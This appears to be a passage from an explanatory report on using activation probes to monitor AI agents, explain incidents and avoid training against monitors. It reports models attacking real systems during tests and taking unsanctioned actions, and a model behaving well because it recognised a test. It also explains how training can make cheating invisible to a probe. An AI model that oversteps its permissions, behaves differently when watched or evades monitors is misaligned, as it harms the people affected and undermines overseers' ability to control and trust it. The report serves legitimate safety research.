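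Lindsey also explains why the team is investing in these monitors anyway. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As text monitors become less informative, even a fairly inaccurate activation monitor may be worth adding if it detects what the text leaves out.

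A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave reasons for caution in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The paper states that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long reasoning, and coding agents typically involve all four. The team had also expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's reasoning.

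In a companion post, Google DeepMind writes that reasoning models are hard to interpret partly because most interpretability methods study how a model computes one token, while a long run involves thousands of tokens that the model samples at random and then reads back. It is hard to tell which of these steps matter, and changing one often leads to a completely different run. Google DeepMind is more positive about using low-compute probes as a first layer of monitoring, and about using interpretability to examine flagged behaviour and reduce false positives.

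OpenAI has since used probes on its own agents in production, so there is less reason than in 2025 to doubt that this is practical. But production use doesn't establish how many bad sessions a monitor misses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in its *Technical primer* (December 2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. OpenAI relies mainly on the model's own alignment and describes monitoring as "an additional layer of protection" in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*.

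### Explaining an incident

After an incident, the overseer needs to know what the agent believed and intended. Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that introduces a security flaw into important monitoring code. If the model was scheming, the developer has to warn others and look for the cause in training, but a smaller correction may be enough if it was confused. The standard of evidence is high, but investigators only have to explain one event, not prove that the model is safe in general.

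How to judge the four incidents that Anthropic assessed depends on what the models believed. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that attacked a company's server made a mistake if it believed the server was part of the simulation, but did something worse if it represented the server as real, even if it wrote that everything was simulated.

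A probe for "this system is real" could help tell these cases apart if it passed the tests for belief described earlier. Its output would have to track the evidence available to the model, not just repeat the instructions. Shifting the decoded state towards "real" should also make the model stop the attack or ask for permission, at least if the model tends to avoid attacking real systems without permission.

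Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning, along with poor operational security and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that has reasoned its way to a convenient belief may represent the server as simulated in both its text and its activations, so a probe would find no conflict between them. Investigators could give the model the same evidence without the incentive to continue. If it then concluded that the server was real, the incentive had probably shaped its earlier belief.

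Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has invested significantly in investigations such as incident assessments, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Translated activations can suggest an answer, and the answers Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported were most convincing when they confirmed them by other methods.

Another incident is unusually well suited to a controlled comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Researchers can use the other 34 runs as controls, just as they can compare successful and failed attempts at the same coding task.

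Such a comparison would include 9 × 34 = 306 pairs of runs. If a probe had no information about which runs went wrong, the standard error of its AUROC would be

√((9 + 34 + 1)/(12 × 9 × 34)) ≈ 0.11

An AUROC would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and the true value would have to be about 0.81 to give an 80% chance of a significant result. Investigators could therefore use the data to detect a strong internal difference but not a subtle one. They would also have to fit the probe on other data, because otherwise it could memorise the nine runs.

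Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer models behaved better in this kind of test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two explanations are improved training and awareness of being tested. The disagreement is hard to settle from text alone, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

An earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how activations can help. According to Henry's summary, the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then steered its activations away from directions associated with that suspicion. The model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though in most settings the rate was 0% to 5%. Steering with random directions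 had neither effect.

The model therefore got a clean result on the original test partly because it recognised the test. Anthropic's researchers think that noticing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and the experiment doesn't show that the model was scheming. Even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%. Google DeepMind warns that steering can have side effects, so researchers have to check that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test.

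### When a probe becomes a training target

A developer with a good probe for cheating may be tempted to train the model to keep the probe's output low. The training would then minimise something like

L = L_task + λ·p

where L_task measures failure at the task, p is the probe's output and λ sets how much the output counts. Training can reduce p by making the model cheat less. It can also reduce p by changing how the model represents cheating, so that the probe no longer detects it. The formula rewards both equally.

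Suppose that a model cheats in 200 of 1,000 runs and the probe flags 180 of them. After training, the probe flags nine. The model now cheats in only ten runs if the probe still catches 90% of the cheating, but in all 200 if the probe now catches 4.5%. The probe's output is the same in both cases, so it no longer shows whether the training worked. Finding out requires another method, such as inspecting a random sample of runs.

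Google DeepMind accepts that enough training pressure will break any method that uses a model's internals as a training target. The team is most optimistic about using light pressure to steer a model towards one of two solutions it could easily learn. It recommends comparing the result with that of improving the training data. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe's detection rate fell to zero, but only when the researchers had access to the probe or controlled the training. Neither of the misuse-detection systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind addresses this problem.

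The pressure can also be indirect. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest probe output, the choice favours versions on which the probe works poorly as well as versions that behave well. Discarding every training run that the probe flags could have a similar effect. A developer can protect at least some of the evidence by keeping one probe out of training and model selection, and regularly checking it against labels from tests and human review.

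Forecasts like those in ANTE remain more reliable under training because execution determines whether they are right. The model can't improve its score just by changing how it represents the program. But it could improve its score by running checks whose results it already knows, so an overseer would still want to look at which checks it chose.
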